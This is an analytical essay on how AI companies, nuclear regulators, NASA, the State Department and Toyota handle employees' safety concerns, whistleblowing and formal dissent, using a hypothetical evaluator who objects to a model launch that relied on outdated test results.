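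Anthropic has changed how it handles complaints about the officer more than once. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the December 2025 version, under which these complaints went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic released a revised policy to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. The July text of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires at least one recipient of such a complaint to be a board member. This is an improvement on paper, but sending the complaint to the president, Daniela Amodei, would still satisfy the rule because she sits on the board. She is also the chief executive's sister, so requiring an independent director would do more to reassure staff whose concerns involve the leadership.

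Anthropic promises to investigate reports of possible noncompliance promptly, correct what it can substantiate and document its findings. Its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't name an investigator, set a deadline or commit the company to telling the reporter what it found. Anthropic's rules on informing the board are firmer than OpenAI's. Directors get a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not the company substantiated them. If the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

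Including unsubstantiated reports in the directors' quarterly update is a good idea, because directors can then notice if four people have complained about the same manager and none of them could prove anything. But a quarterly update won't help if an evaluator reports a concern nine days before a launch, because customers may have been using the model for two months by the time the directors see the report.

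| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers, or Compliance or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Who looks into it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts | The framework names nobody |
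| Anonymous route | Integrity Line | Integrity Line | An outside reporting platform |
| Deadline | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days | None | "Promptly" |
| What reaches the board | Serious allegations, at the company's discretion | Concerns that reviewers choose to escalate | A quarterly update on all reports, and prompt notice of substantiated, material risks |
| What the reporter learns | The outcome, within limits | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" | The framework makes no promise |

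The companies' policies also differ in what they cover. OpenAI's covers concerns ranging from bullying to bribery. As AIWI pointed out, Anthropic's excludes legal violations and misconduct unrelated to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it handled these under other policies, which it hadn't published.

Anthropic also shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. OpenAI's policy has no such check. Until July, Anthropic had to share the complete reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It narrowed the rule because some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The rest of those staff still see a version with minimal redactions. Two hundred readers are probably enough to catch most errors, provided the company doesn't choose people who are unlikely to object.

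### Conversations that start no investigation

Both companies let staff raise a concern without starting a formal investigation. OpenAI states that its review of AI safety concerns "is not considered a formal investigation in nature". The reviewers try to determine whether the right people are making, or have made, a decision with enough information, not necessarily whether the decision was correct.

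This would work well for the evaluator if the vice-president who approved the launch had assumed the results were current. The reviewers would find that she lacked an important fact, and she could think again. But if she knew the results were three weeks old and approved the launch anyway, the reviewers could close the matter without anyone reexamining whether old results were good enough for a model that had just become better at programming.

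OpenAI can reasonably argue that compliance staff aren't experts on cyberattacks and shouldn't overrule those who are. But the policy also involves subject experts, who could give a short written opinion on the decision itself.

Anthropic's February revision added what the company calls a pathway for informal inquiries about potential violations. An employee can discuss a concern with someone who knows the rules, but this doesn't start an investigation unless somebody files a report.

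This has several advantages. The evaluator may be wrong, because another team may have repeated the test on Friday and not yet uploaded the results. A short conversation would establish this without anyone accusing her manager. Staff who believe they need solid data before they speak can also ask a question long before they would file a report. And if every question led to interviews and document searches, managers would dread questions and staff would soon stop asking them.

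A concern raised informally can lapse through politeness. The evaluator describes the old results on Monday to someone who says they sound worth checking. She thinks he will check, while he thinks she will file a report if it really matters. Nine days later the model is out, and neither of them has broken the policy. She may also find it harder to file a report after a friendly conversation, since doing so suggests that he let her down. She can no longer report anonymously in any useful sense, because he knows who raised the subject.

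On balance the informal routes seem worth having, since a company without them would hear about fewer problems, and later. But they need a default that stops concerns from lapsing. Whoever hears the question could write it down and answer it within three working days, or before the launch if that is sooner. If no answer comes, the question would automatically become a report unless the employee withdrew it. An employee should be able to refuse a written record, but the company should then tell her plainly that nothing further will happen. The default would take a few minutes per conversation. It would also let the company count how many questions become reports, which would be some evidence of how often concerns lapse.

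### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares OpenAI's 13-page January policy with the three-page version published in October 2024. AIWI had evaluated the old version with outside whistleblowing experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In a preliminary review, AIWI judged that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it had marked as critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is hard to know how many of the changes AIWI caused.

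AIWI describes the three critical improvements as follows:

- Compliance now coordinates reports. The old policy relied heavily on the Legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company.
- AI safety concerns have a category of their own, with examples and a review that can lead to a board committee.
- Reporters get an acknowledgement and an update by fixed dates, and OpenAI checks on them after some kinds of case, such as harassment or retaliation.

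AIWI gives the policy too much credit for its deadlines. They appear only in the part on misconduct, and the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, so an evaluator who reports a safety concern isn't guaranteed a response by those deadlines.

AIWI also found that several weaknesses of the old policy remained. For example, the policy still doesn't show how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR or the executives whose decisions it may have to review, and it doesn't set out a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. An evaluator whose concern involves the chief executive would want to know who can dismiss the head of Compliance.

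The lack of an appeal is just as serious. If Compliance decides that the right people approved the launch, the evaluator has no defined way to take her concern to the Safety and Security Committee herself. Only the reviewers who turned her down can send it there. An appeal would be useful even if, as OpenAI points out, people can disagree about safety in good faith and some reporters will remain dissatisfied. If staff raised 100 safety concerns a year and appealed a fifth of them, a reviewer who spent two days on each appeal would need 40 working days, which a company of OpenAI's size can easily spare.

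Outside the European Union, the policy doesn't require OpenAI to get a reporter's consent before sharing their identity with others who need to know. The policy also doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing figures on the channel's use or outcomes. AIWI also noted that the policy omits some of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates to the reporter, although OpenAI has to follow the law regardless. The policy seems to go further than the law in one respect, because it doesn't restrict the anonymous line to the employees SB 53 covers.

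AIWI's most basic objection is that employees may not be able to enforce any of this. An internal policy creates no legal rights unless it explicitly says so, and American technology companies normally employ people at will. OpenAI bans retaliation in broad terms, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who receives her first bad review a month after reporting a concern would have to argue that the review was retaliation, and the policy alone might not be enough to get her case to court.

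### A lawyer first, or the company first?

For these reasons AIWI advises staff at any frontier AI company to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern. A lawyer can tell them which laws apply, check their contracts for clauses that could cost them equity, and help them document the problem legally. AIWI also suggests finding out how the company has treated people who spoke up before, and considering whether senior managers already know about the problem. It quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit that goes further and advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports.

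OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report internally so that it can understand issues early and deal with them, but says they can go to a government authority at any time without notifying the company. The case for reporting internally first is strongest when time is short. A colleague could rerun the evaluator's test by Thursday, whereas an official at the Attorney General's office might need the full nine days to learn what the test was for. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) also said that its technology matters for national security and that its ban on revealing trade secrets still applies except where the law protects a disclosure.

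Some AI companies have made this argument harder to accept. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A company that wants staff to trust its internal channel shouldn't treat a request to see its whistleblowing policy as a legal threat.

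AIWI also cites figures relevant to the risk of reporting internally. It says 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases in 2021 had reported internally first, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. Like the 90% claim, the second figure shows little by itself, but the first allows a rough comparison. If 1,000 people reported, 100 of them suffered retaliation and these percentages held, 95 of the 750 who went to their employer first would be victims (about 13%), compared with five of the other 250 (2%).

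This is still weak evidence, because the two percentages describe different groups, and whistleblowers whose cases succeed may differ from the rest. One simple explanation for the gap is that an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. If that is the reason, a truly anonymous internal line might give much of the same protection as going to a regulator.

AIWI's advice makes most sense for someone about to accuse a senior manager or hand over documents. The evaluator doesn't need a lawyer to ask a colleague whether anyone has rerun the test. If staff followed the advice for questions like that, companies would lose the early conversations in which people fix most problems. She could sensibly ask first, then arrange to speak to a lawyer in case the answer is bad.

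A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed the limits of the protection in its policy. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation confirmed they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. A Democratic congressman suggested the company was firing whistleblowers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cited the dismissals as evidence that it is dangerous to leave AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch co-leads AIWI, so he is not a neutral observer, but he probably hears from more worried insiders than most people do.

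OpenAI didn't identify the information or the organisation, so outsiders can't judge whether the three were warning of a danger or were careless with secrets. OpenAI's policy promises protection for reports made through its internal channels and to public authorities, such as regulators, the police and Congress, but not for reports to private safety groups, however expert. An employee who asks such a group for an independent technical opinion on a strange result therefore takes a real risk. AIWI offers a service that lets insiders consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. This is safer, but some questions must be very hard to ask under that restriction.

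### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published

In December 2025, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published either nothing about their whistleblowing policies or only fragments. On 27 January 2026 it reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs, and no full policy from any of the three has emerged since. Any of these companies covered by SB 53's rules for large developers should have an anonymous channel, whether or not it publishes the details. As listed companies, Google and Meta must also let staff complain confidentially to a board committee about accounting, but that channel is little use to someone reporting a skipped safety test.

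AIWI warns that the faults in OpenAI's system are not a sign that it is worse than its rivals', since critics can only list the faults of a policy they can see. It thinks the unpublished systems are unlikely to be stronger. That is a guess, although a company with an excellent policy would have little reason to hide it.

Publishing the policy also helps staff. An employee who feels uncomfortable asking about the procedures, as one of the insiders interviewed in 2025 did, can read it on her own computer and show it to a lawyer. Candidates can read it before accepting a job.

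### A skipped test at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants have dealt with missed tests for decades. For example, a technician at an American plant might discover that nobody tested a backup pump on schedule.

1. She files a condition report, a short note that any worker can write about anything from a leaking valve to a missing signature. Federal rules require operators to identify and correct problems with safety equipment promptly, and a plant typically handles thousands of these reports a year.
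2. The shift manager considers at once what the missed test means for the reactor. Under the standard operating limits in American licences, the crew generally has 24 hours to carry it out, or the test's normal interval if that is longer, and must evaluate the risk if the delay exceeds a day. If the pump then fails, the crew has to treat it as out of service, which may mean shutting the reactor down.
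3. Managers from several departments rank the report by its importance to safety and give it an owner and a due date.
4. If the technician doesn't trust her managers or dislikes their answer, she can go to the employee concerns programme. Its staff work outside the chain of command that runs the reactor. They discuss how far they can keep her name confidential, pass on anything urgent, investigate, and tell her what they found.
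5. She can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at any point, including to the inspectors who work at the plant. The Commission aims to acknowledge a concern within 30 days, and writes again when it has finished looking into it.

Staff at the plant usually report problems in writing. Most problems never reach the employee concerns programme, because staff have already used a condition report to assign them an owner and a date. OpenAI prefers to handle safety concerns in ordinary discussion, which may leave no record, and tracks only those that staff escalate. An AI company could copy the plant fairly easily, since its engineers already log software bugs in a shared system and could log a skipped test there too.

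The plant also deals with the untested pump before turning to the person who forgot to test it. The technician doesn't need to know her manager's motives, because the same deadline applies whether he was busy, mistaken or dishonest. At OpenAI, the evaluator's deadlines may depend on whether the breach was intentional, which people often find out last.

The comparison has limits. A pump test has a known procedure and a pass mark, and it hardly changes from year to year. AI companies keep replacing their tests as models improve, and may reasonably drop one that no longer gives useful information. That is a reason to record who dropped it and why. A company could also adopt its own rule for missed tests, requiring it either to run the test before the launch or to have a named person sign a statement that the launch can go ahead without it.

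In a 1996 policy statement, the Commission also asked operators to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", where managers encourage staff to raise concerns, review them promptly, rank them by their importance to safety and resolve them. Managers should also give timely feedback to the person who raised the concern and to other employees. Asking them to tell other employees is unusual but sensible, because people decide whether to speak up partly by what happened to the last person who did. OpenAI's policy covers only feedback to the person who raised the concern.

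Guidance from 2005 adds practical suggestions, such as training managers, surveying staff, and having senior people review a proposed punishment to check that it isn't retaliation. Neither the statement nor the guidance is binding. The Commission can fine a plant for retaliation, but not just because its staff are afraid to talk. It can, however, write publicly to an operator to ask how it plans to address that fear.

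The Commission wrote its policy after learning that good procedures can fail. The Millstone plant in Connecticut had a programme for employee concerns in the early 1990s, yet staff who raised safety issues met with hostility, and the problem became national news in 1996. That October the Commission ordered the owner to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay for an independent team to oversee it. All three of the plant's reactors were shut down at the time because of wider safety problems, and the first restarted in 1998.

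Before the owner of Millstone could sell electricity from the plant again, it had to convince its regulator that staff could speak up. No AI company faces such a requirement. Anthropic has committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its framework's main procedures, but Anthropic commissions the review, which covers only procedure. A reviewer could confirm that the reporting line existed and that the board received its quarterly updates even if evaluators were too frightened to use the line.

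Something similar happened at Watts Bar, a plant in Tennessee that also had formal channels for staff concerns. In March 2016 the Commission told the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, that licensed control-room operators feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns. The plant was one of the most closely regulated workplaces in the country and had government inspectors on site.

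## Disputing a decision and criticising management

Suppose the evaluator at the AI company learns that nobody has broken a rule. The safety framework didn't require a second cyberattack test, her manager had read the old results carefully, and the vice-president who approved the launch knew how old they were. The evaluator still thinks the launch is a mistake.

A misconduct channel handles technical disputes badly. Its investigators ask whether anyone broke a law or a policy, find that nobody did, and close the case. To get a case opened at all, an employee may have to accuse her manager of something she doesn't believe he did. Investigators also keep cases private to protect the accused, whereas a technical dispute usually benefits from more experts joining in. A compliance officer who can't judge a cyberattack test will probably ask the company's leading expert on them, who may be the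 vice-president the employee is criticising.

An employee who disputes a decision needs her argument read and answered by someone who understands the subject and didn't make the decision. NASA guaranteed its engineers something similar only after it had lost two shuttle crews.

### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch.

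NASA managers on the conference call objected strongly. One said the advice appalled him, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again but stopped when they saw it was having no effect. A senior vice-president then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers and told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

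Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the engineers, who were used to having to prove a launch safe, had been expected to prove this one unsafe. The change mattered because their evidence was mixed. Their charts showed seal damage on a warm day as well as a cold one, and left out the flights with no damage. The commission included those flights and found that the seals had shown heat damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. A reviewer with an extra day and no stake in the launch going ahead might well have asked for that comparison.

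The NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the dispute. Thiokol had changed its advice, so the managers who had been on the call considered the matter settled and didn't pass it on.

### Columbia

In January 2003, film of the space shuttle Columbia's launch showed a piece of foam insulation hitting the left wing. The engineers estimating the damage wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle counted three requests for images, none made through the route that mission managers recognised. When the manager in charge asked who needed the pictures, she found nobody with a formal requirement for them, and NASA withdrew a request that had already reached the Defense Department.

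The engineers then heard that they had to show a mandatory need for the images, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. In it he cited the instruction to staff on NASA's own posters to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and its crew of seven died.

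Pictures might not have saved the crew, though the investigators thought that another shuttle could have attempted a rescue, at considerable risk, if NASA had understood the damage early in the flight. A campaign to encourage speaking up might have persuaded Rocha to send his email, but it would not have helped Boisjoly, because he had spoken plainly and the managers he spoke to overruled him.

### Technical authority and formal dissent

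After the Columbia accident, the investigators recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements to engineers who didn't answer to the shuttle programme or depend on its budget. NASA calls this technical authority, and now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Project managers who want to depart from a technical requirement need the agreement of someone whose pay and promotion they don't control.

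NASA also wrote a procedure for dissent. An engineer who dislikes a decision can come round to it, disagree but support it, or ask for a formal dissent, which works like this:

1. She and the person she disagrees with write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their two positions and what each recommends.
2. They present it together to the next level of management, including the technical authority.
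3. If she still thinks the answer is wrong, she can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA.

Writing the joint account may be the most useful step. Two people who have to agree on the facts about cold launches will probably notice that most of the launches are missing from the chart. Senior officials also receive the dissent with the decision, so they can't mistake a disputed launch for a unanimous one.

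In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded that the shuttle Discovery wasn't ready to fly, because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely that July. Griffin knew what he was overruling and why, though one safe flight doesn't show that he was right.

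It is hard to say how well the procedure works for people less senior than a chief engineer. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found that NASA also had an ombudsman and an anonymous option for dissent, but that NASA measured the results only through questions in its safety culture surveys.

An AI company could create a technical authority by giving its evaluators a budget that the head of product can't cut, and requiring their agreement before anyone skips a test. The vice-president could still get them overruled, but only by taking the disagreement to someone senior to them both.

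### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects nuclear plants to listen to their workers. Its own staff can dispute a decision in writing by filing a differing professional opinion, which the agency must review and answer. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one. Repairs would take much longer, so the owner asked to run it this way for up to 21 days and then for up to 62. The NRC approved both requests, and some of its staff filed opinions against the approvals.

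The NRC (2023) set out the procedure in a directive. Someone who filed a similar opinion under it would go through these steps:

1. She discusses her view with her supervisor or the managers responsible for the decision. The NRC expects most disputes to end here. If the decision is still a draft, she can use a separate process, called non-concurrence, to object before it becomes final.
2. Once the decision is official, she fills in a form that describes the position she disputes, her own view, the alternatives, and what could happen if the agency doesn't listen. She rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue, and can suggest reviewers. Her managers should give her working time to do this.
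3. A programme manager aims to screen the form within ten business days. He may also bring her and the decision-maker together to try to settle the matter, with a goal of ten more.
4. The agency consults her and appoints a panel of employees who know the subject and are independent of the issue.
5. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision and gives her the reasons. The goal is 135 business days from the day she filed.
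6. She can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days.

The NRC sends allegations of misconduct to its inspector general instead, and asks people who file opinions to avoid naming anyone. This keeps the argument focused on the decision and makes it easier for managers to change their minds without seeming to admit misconduct.

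The procedure is slow. An opinion and an appeal that both met their time goals would take 212 business days, or about ten months, and Palo Verde's 62 days would have ended long before a panel reported. Senior managers can act at once on an opinion about an immediate danger, but someone has to persuade them that the danger is immediate. For a launch nine days away, non-concurrence is the better model because it applies before the decision. But when Harrison looked at it, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the disputed document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection.

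Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC introduced a revised programme on 6 March 2026 to cut the time each case takes. Congress had told the agency to keep the effect of dissent on decisions and schedules in proportion to the safety significance of the issue raised, and an official told Nuclear News that many of the issues weren't very significant. Spending less time on small complaints is reasonable, but people who file opinions often do so because they think their managers have underestimated the danger. If the agency judges how significant an issue is before deciding how quickly to review it, it could prejudge the dispute.

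### How people fared after filing

The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions since 2004, of which 24 had been decided and one withdrawn. It surveyed the 12 people who had filed opinions and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, eight considered the panel knowledgeable and independent, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award.

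These are good results, but the survey missed everyone who had left, and they may have been the least satisfied. Other staff were less confident. In an agency-wide survey, 15% were unwilling to use the process, 18% worried that it could affect their careers, and another 46% weren't sure.

People who had used non-concurrence gave a much worse account. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), about three quarters of those surveyed reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before it decided.

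In a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, all the respondents felt that they had been left out of work activities and passed over for advancement, according to Utility Dive, though there may have been very few of them. The NRC blacked out the response figures in the version it released because so few people had received the survey that the numbers could have identified them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of the agency, took the results as evidence of a chilling effect, in which fear of reprisal discourages staff from speaking up, because "at least one worker" felt that filing had brought negative consequences. The NRC concluded in its study, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), that the data didn't prove widespread reprisal, but that the perception of it might keep staff quiet.

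The good and bad results may both be accurate. A panel can give someone a fair hearing while people in her own office stop inviting her to meetings, which a rule for choosing panels does not prevent.

None of these figures measures how often an opinion changed a decision. Harrison found broad agreement among those interviewed that the NRC should keep its programmes even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That view seems too generous to the programmes, because 20 polite refusals in a row would convince most staff that filing was pointless. Harrison also found that people who filed mostly worried about whether the process worked, while those who decided the cases mostly worried about how long it took.

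### The Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could challenge foreign policy without going through their bosses. Messages go to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who circulate them to senior officials and are supposed to send a full reply within 30 to 60 working days. The department forbids retaliation.

One of the earliest dissents came from Dacca in April 1971, when 20 American officials signed a cable protesting that their government hadn't condemned the Pakistani army's killing of civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed the cable and sent it. The White House kept supporting Pakistan, and Blood lost his post.

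Later dissents often reached the newspapers. In 2016, the *New York Times* obtained a memo in which 51 diplomats called for air strikes against the Syrian government. The policy stayed the same. About 1,000 people signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, and drafts leaked before they submitted it. His press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. In July 2021, 23 people at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse, as it did the following month. The Secretary of State said he had read their cable and replied to it. When Congress demanded a copy, his department resisted for months, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent.

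| | NASA formal dissent | NRC differing professional opinion | Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who considers it | The next level of management and the technical authority | An independent panel, then a senior manager | The Secretary's policy planning staff |
| Appeal | Up to the head of NASA | To the top staff official or the commissioners | None |
| Target for an answer | No fixed period | 135 business days | 30 to 60 working days |

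The channel's weakness probably encourages the leaks. Dissenters are guaranteed a reply, but it is written by people who work for the Secretary whose policy is in dispute. A diplomat who expects a courteous letter and no change has more reason to collect hundreds of signatures, and a memo with that many signatures rarely stays secret. In fairness to the department, no panel of experts could have settled whether to bomb Syria, because the decision depended on political judgement as well as facts. The same is true of some arguments inside AI companies, such as whether to sell a model to an army.

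The NRC gives dissenting staff a lawful way to reach the public. It publishes summaries of its decisions on their opinions and may release the main records if the person who filed the opinion asks. Outside overseers can also request written objections. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting dozens of its rules, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requested non-concurrences that NRC staff had filed. Managers worried about such requests have a reason to prefer that staff object in conversation, which leaves no document to hand over.

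### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A company that dislikes this much conflict may prefer to appoint a devil's advocate, as some teams already do. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with real dissenters in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Small groups discussed a problem with one member who either held a minority view or argued for it at the experimenters' request. The groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Listening to a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further reasons for what they already believed.

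In related work, Nemeth's team varied whether the group knew what the devil's advocate herself thought, and real dissent still did better. This may be because people can't persuade someone out of a role she is playing, so they don't try very hard, and they don't have to wonder whether she has noticed something they missed.

These experiments were short laboratory discussions among people with nothing at stake, and they measured ideas, not the results of real decisions. Earlier research had found that groups with a devil's advocate often decided better than groups in which nobody objected, so an AI company with no dissenters could gain from appointing a devil's advocate. But if the evaluator already thinks the launch is wrong, the chair should give her the time instead. She will probably be harder to deal with than an appointed critic, but she knows which test she doesn't trust.

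### OpenAI's three questions

In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to pause and consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." The company also says it values and protects good-faith disagreement, and still wants to hear about decisions that raise safety concerns.

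Much of this is sensible, because a company makes thousands of decisions a year and its staff will disagree with many of them. An employee who treats every lost argument as a scandal will exhaust her colleagues, and they may stop listening before she finds something serious.

Asking these questions would not have exposed the mistake in the decision to launch Challenger, though. Thiokol's managers presumably didn't want to kill anyone, and they had debated the seals for hours. Only the question about sound reasoning would have helped Boisjoly, but he and his managers gave opposite answers to it. An employee who doubts her own standing may also assume that cleverer people must have had their reasons, and the unwritten rules against embarrassing the boss already encourage roughly the same deference.

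OpenAI could add questions that are easier to check. Did the person who made the decision hear the objection from someone who believed it? Did anyone have to prove the launch unsafe, rather than safe? What result would change the decision? If the evaluator can't answer the last question, she has good reason to ask for a written reply. At present she would go through the review of safety concerns, which mainly checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information.

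### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The chief executive is the hardest person to criticise through an internal procedure, because nearly everyone who might review the complaint works for him. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

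The complaints had come from senior executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared that Altman would find a way to suppress the complaints if he learned of them.

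Altman's critics therefore reached the directors, but only because one of the critics sat on the board. An evaluator with the same worries had no comparable route. The directors also had no investigators. They relied heavily on two executives and couldn't question other people widely without alerting Altman. Afterwards, they gave the staff almost no explanation. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met.

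A law firm that OpenAI later hired found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust, and noted that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders can't judge the accusations. A fair process would have protected both sides, because Altman could have answered the memo and the directors could have shown staff that someone had checked it.

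### Internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that these developers employ internal auditors, as banks and listed companies commonly do. Internal auditors work for the company but report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and stay independent of senior management. Directors are mostly part-time and otherwise depend on what executives tell them. For example, if a chief risk officer reported that a model had passed its tests, the head of internal audit would tell the directors how far they could rely on those tests.

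Schuett expects three benefits from auditors. They could find practices that don't work, for instance by sitting in when staff discuss worrying test results and challenging convenient interpretations. They could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, who may trust them more than a department that answers to the chief executive.

This would give the evaluator limited help. An auditor probably couldn't tell her whether three-week-old results were good enough, but he could tell the directors that the company had launched four models in a row on old results, that evaluators had objected each time, and that nobody had written down a reason for overruling them. Directors can act on a pattern like that without understanding cyberattacks.

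Schuett thinks it is difficult to say what internal audit would have changed in the 2023 crisis. It could have given Sutskever someone to tell other than his fellow directors. Auditors with a routine right to read documents and interview executives might have checked the memo without causing alarm, but they couldn't have made the staff accept the result.

Schuett also warns that audit slows work down, that its value depends on how good the auditors are, and that senior managers can capture it. Capture seems the most serious risk in a company with a dominant founder. The board, not the chief executive, should appoint the head of audit, set her pay and approve any dismissal. She should also meet the directors regularly without executives present. Research linking internal audit to fewer frauds and stronger controls comes mainly from ordinary companies and is largely correlational, so it gives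 more reason to try internal audit than to expect much from it.

### When the argument should stop

An organisation eventually has to act on a decision that some of its staff think is wrong. Once the NRC has made a final decision on an employee's opinion, it requires the employee to work in line with that decision even if they disagree with it. It won't normally consider the same issue again without significant new information.

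Ending the argument once a decision is made probably helps dissenters, though it can look like a way to silence them. If an objection could hold up a launch indefinitely, the most cautious person in the company would control every launch, and managers would try hard to prevent objections. Managers can listen more generously when they know when the argument will end. Colleagues also need to plan, and they can't prepare a release while one team is still disputing the decision to make it.

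It is only fair to treat the decision as final if the evaluator has had a proper answer. She and her manager could spend two of the nine days before the launch writing a joint page on where they agree and disagree. Two experts from outside the project could then take three days to review it. The vice-president would then decide, give written reasons and name a result that would make her reconsider, such as the finished model breaking into a system that the old version couldn't. Someone senior to her would read the page and her reply before the launch, and both would stay in the launch file for the directors.

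After that, the evaluator should help with the launch or ask to work on something else. She shouldn't have to pretend to agree, and the company shouldn't call the decision unanimous or stop her from going to a regulator. At the NRC, employees who file an opinion keep their right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or to Congress.

The company should also allow more time for argument when it can't reverse the decision. If it sells access to a model through its own servers and the evaluator turns out to be right, it can withdraw the model the same day. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a record of her warning will be of little use.

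## Calling for help at once and stopping work

Written dissent takes days at best. A car worker who finds that a bolt won't tighten has about a minute before the car moves to the next station, and Toyota gives its assembly workers a cord to pull when they find a problem like this.

### The andon cord

*Andon* is a Japanese word for a lantern, and Toyota uses it for the lit board that shows which worker needs help. Pulling the cord is first of all a way to ask for that help:

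1. A worker sees a fault or a missing part, or realises that she is falling behind, and pulls the cord.
2. A light comes on and a tune plays, but the line keeps moving.
3. Her team leader, who looks after perhaps half a dozen people and works close by, comes over and asks what is wrong.
4. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of her station, the leader cancels the call and the line never stops.
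5. If they don't, that section of the line stops automatically until they have dealt with it.

The worker never has to judge whether her problem justifies stopping a factory. She only has to notice it.

People can hardly think badly of someone for asking for help when all her colleagues do it all day. Mike Rother's *Toyota Kata* (2009), a book about how Toyota manages people, describes a plant where workers pulled a cord to call for help about 1,000 times a shift, or roughly once every 29 seconds over eight hours. When the number fell to 700, the president wasn't pleased, and told staff that either they had stopped calling for help, or they had fewer problems and the plant could run with less slack until the number of calls rose again.

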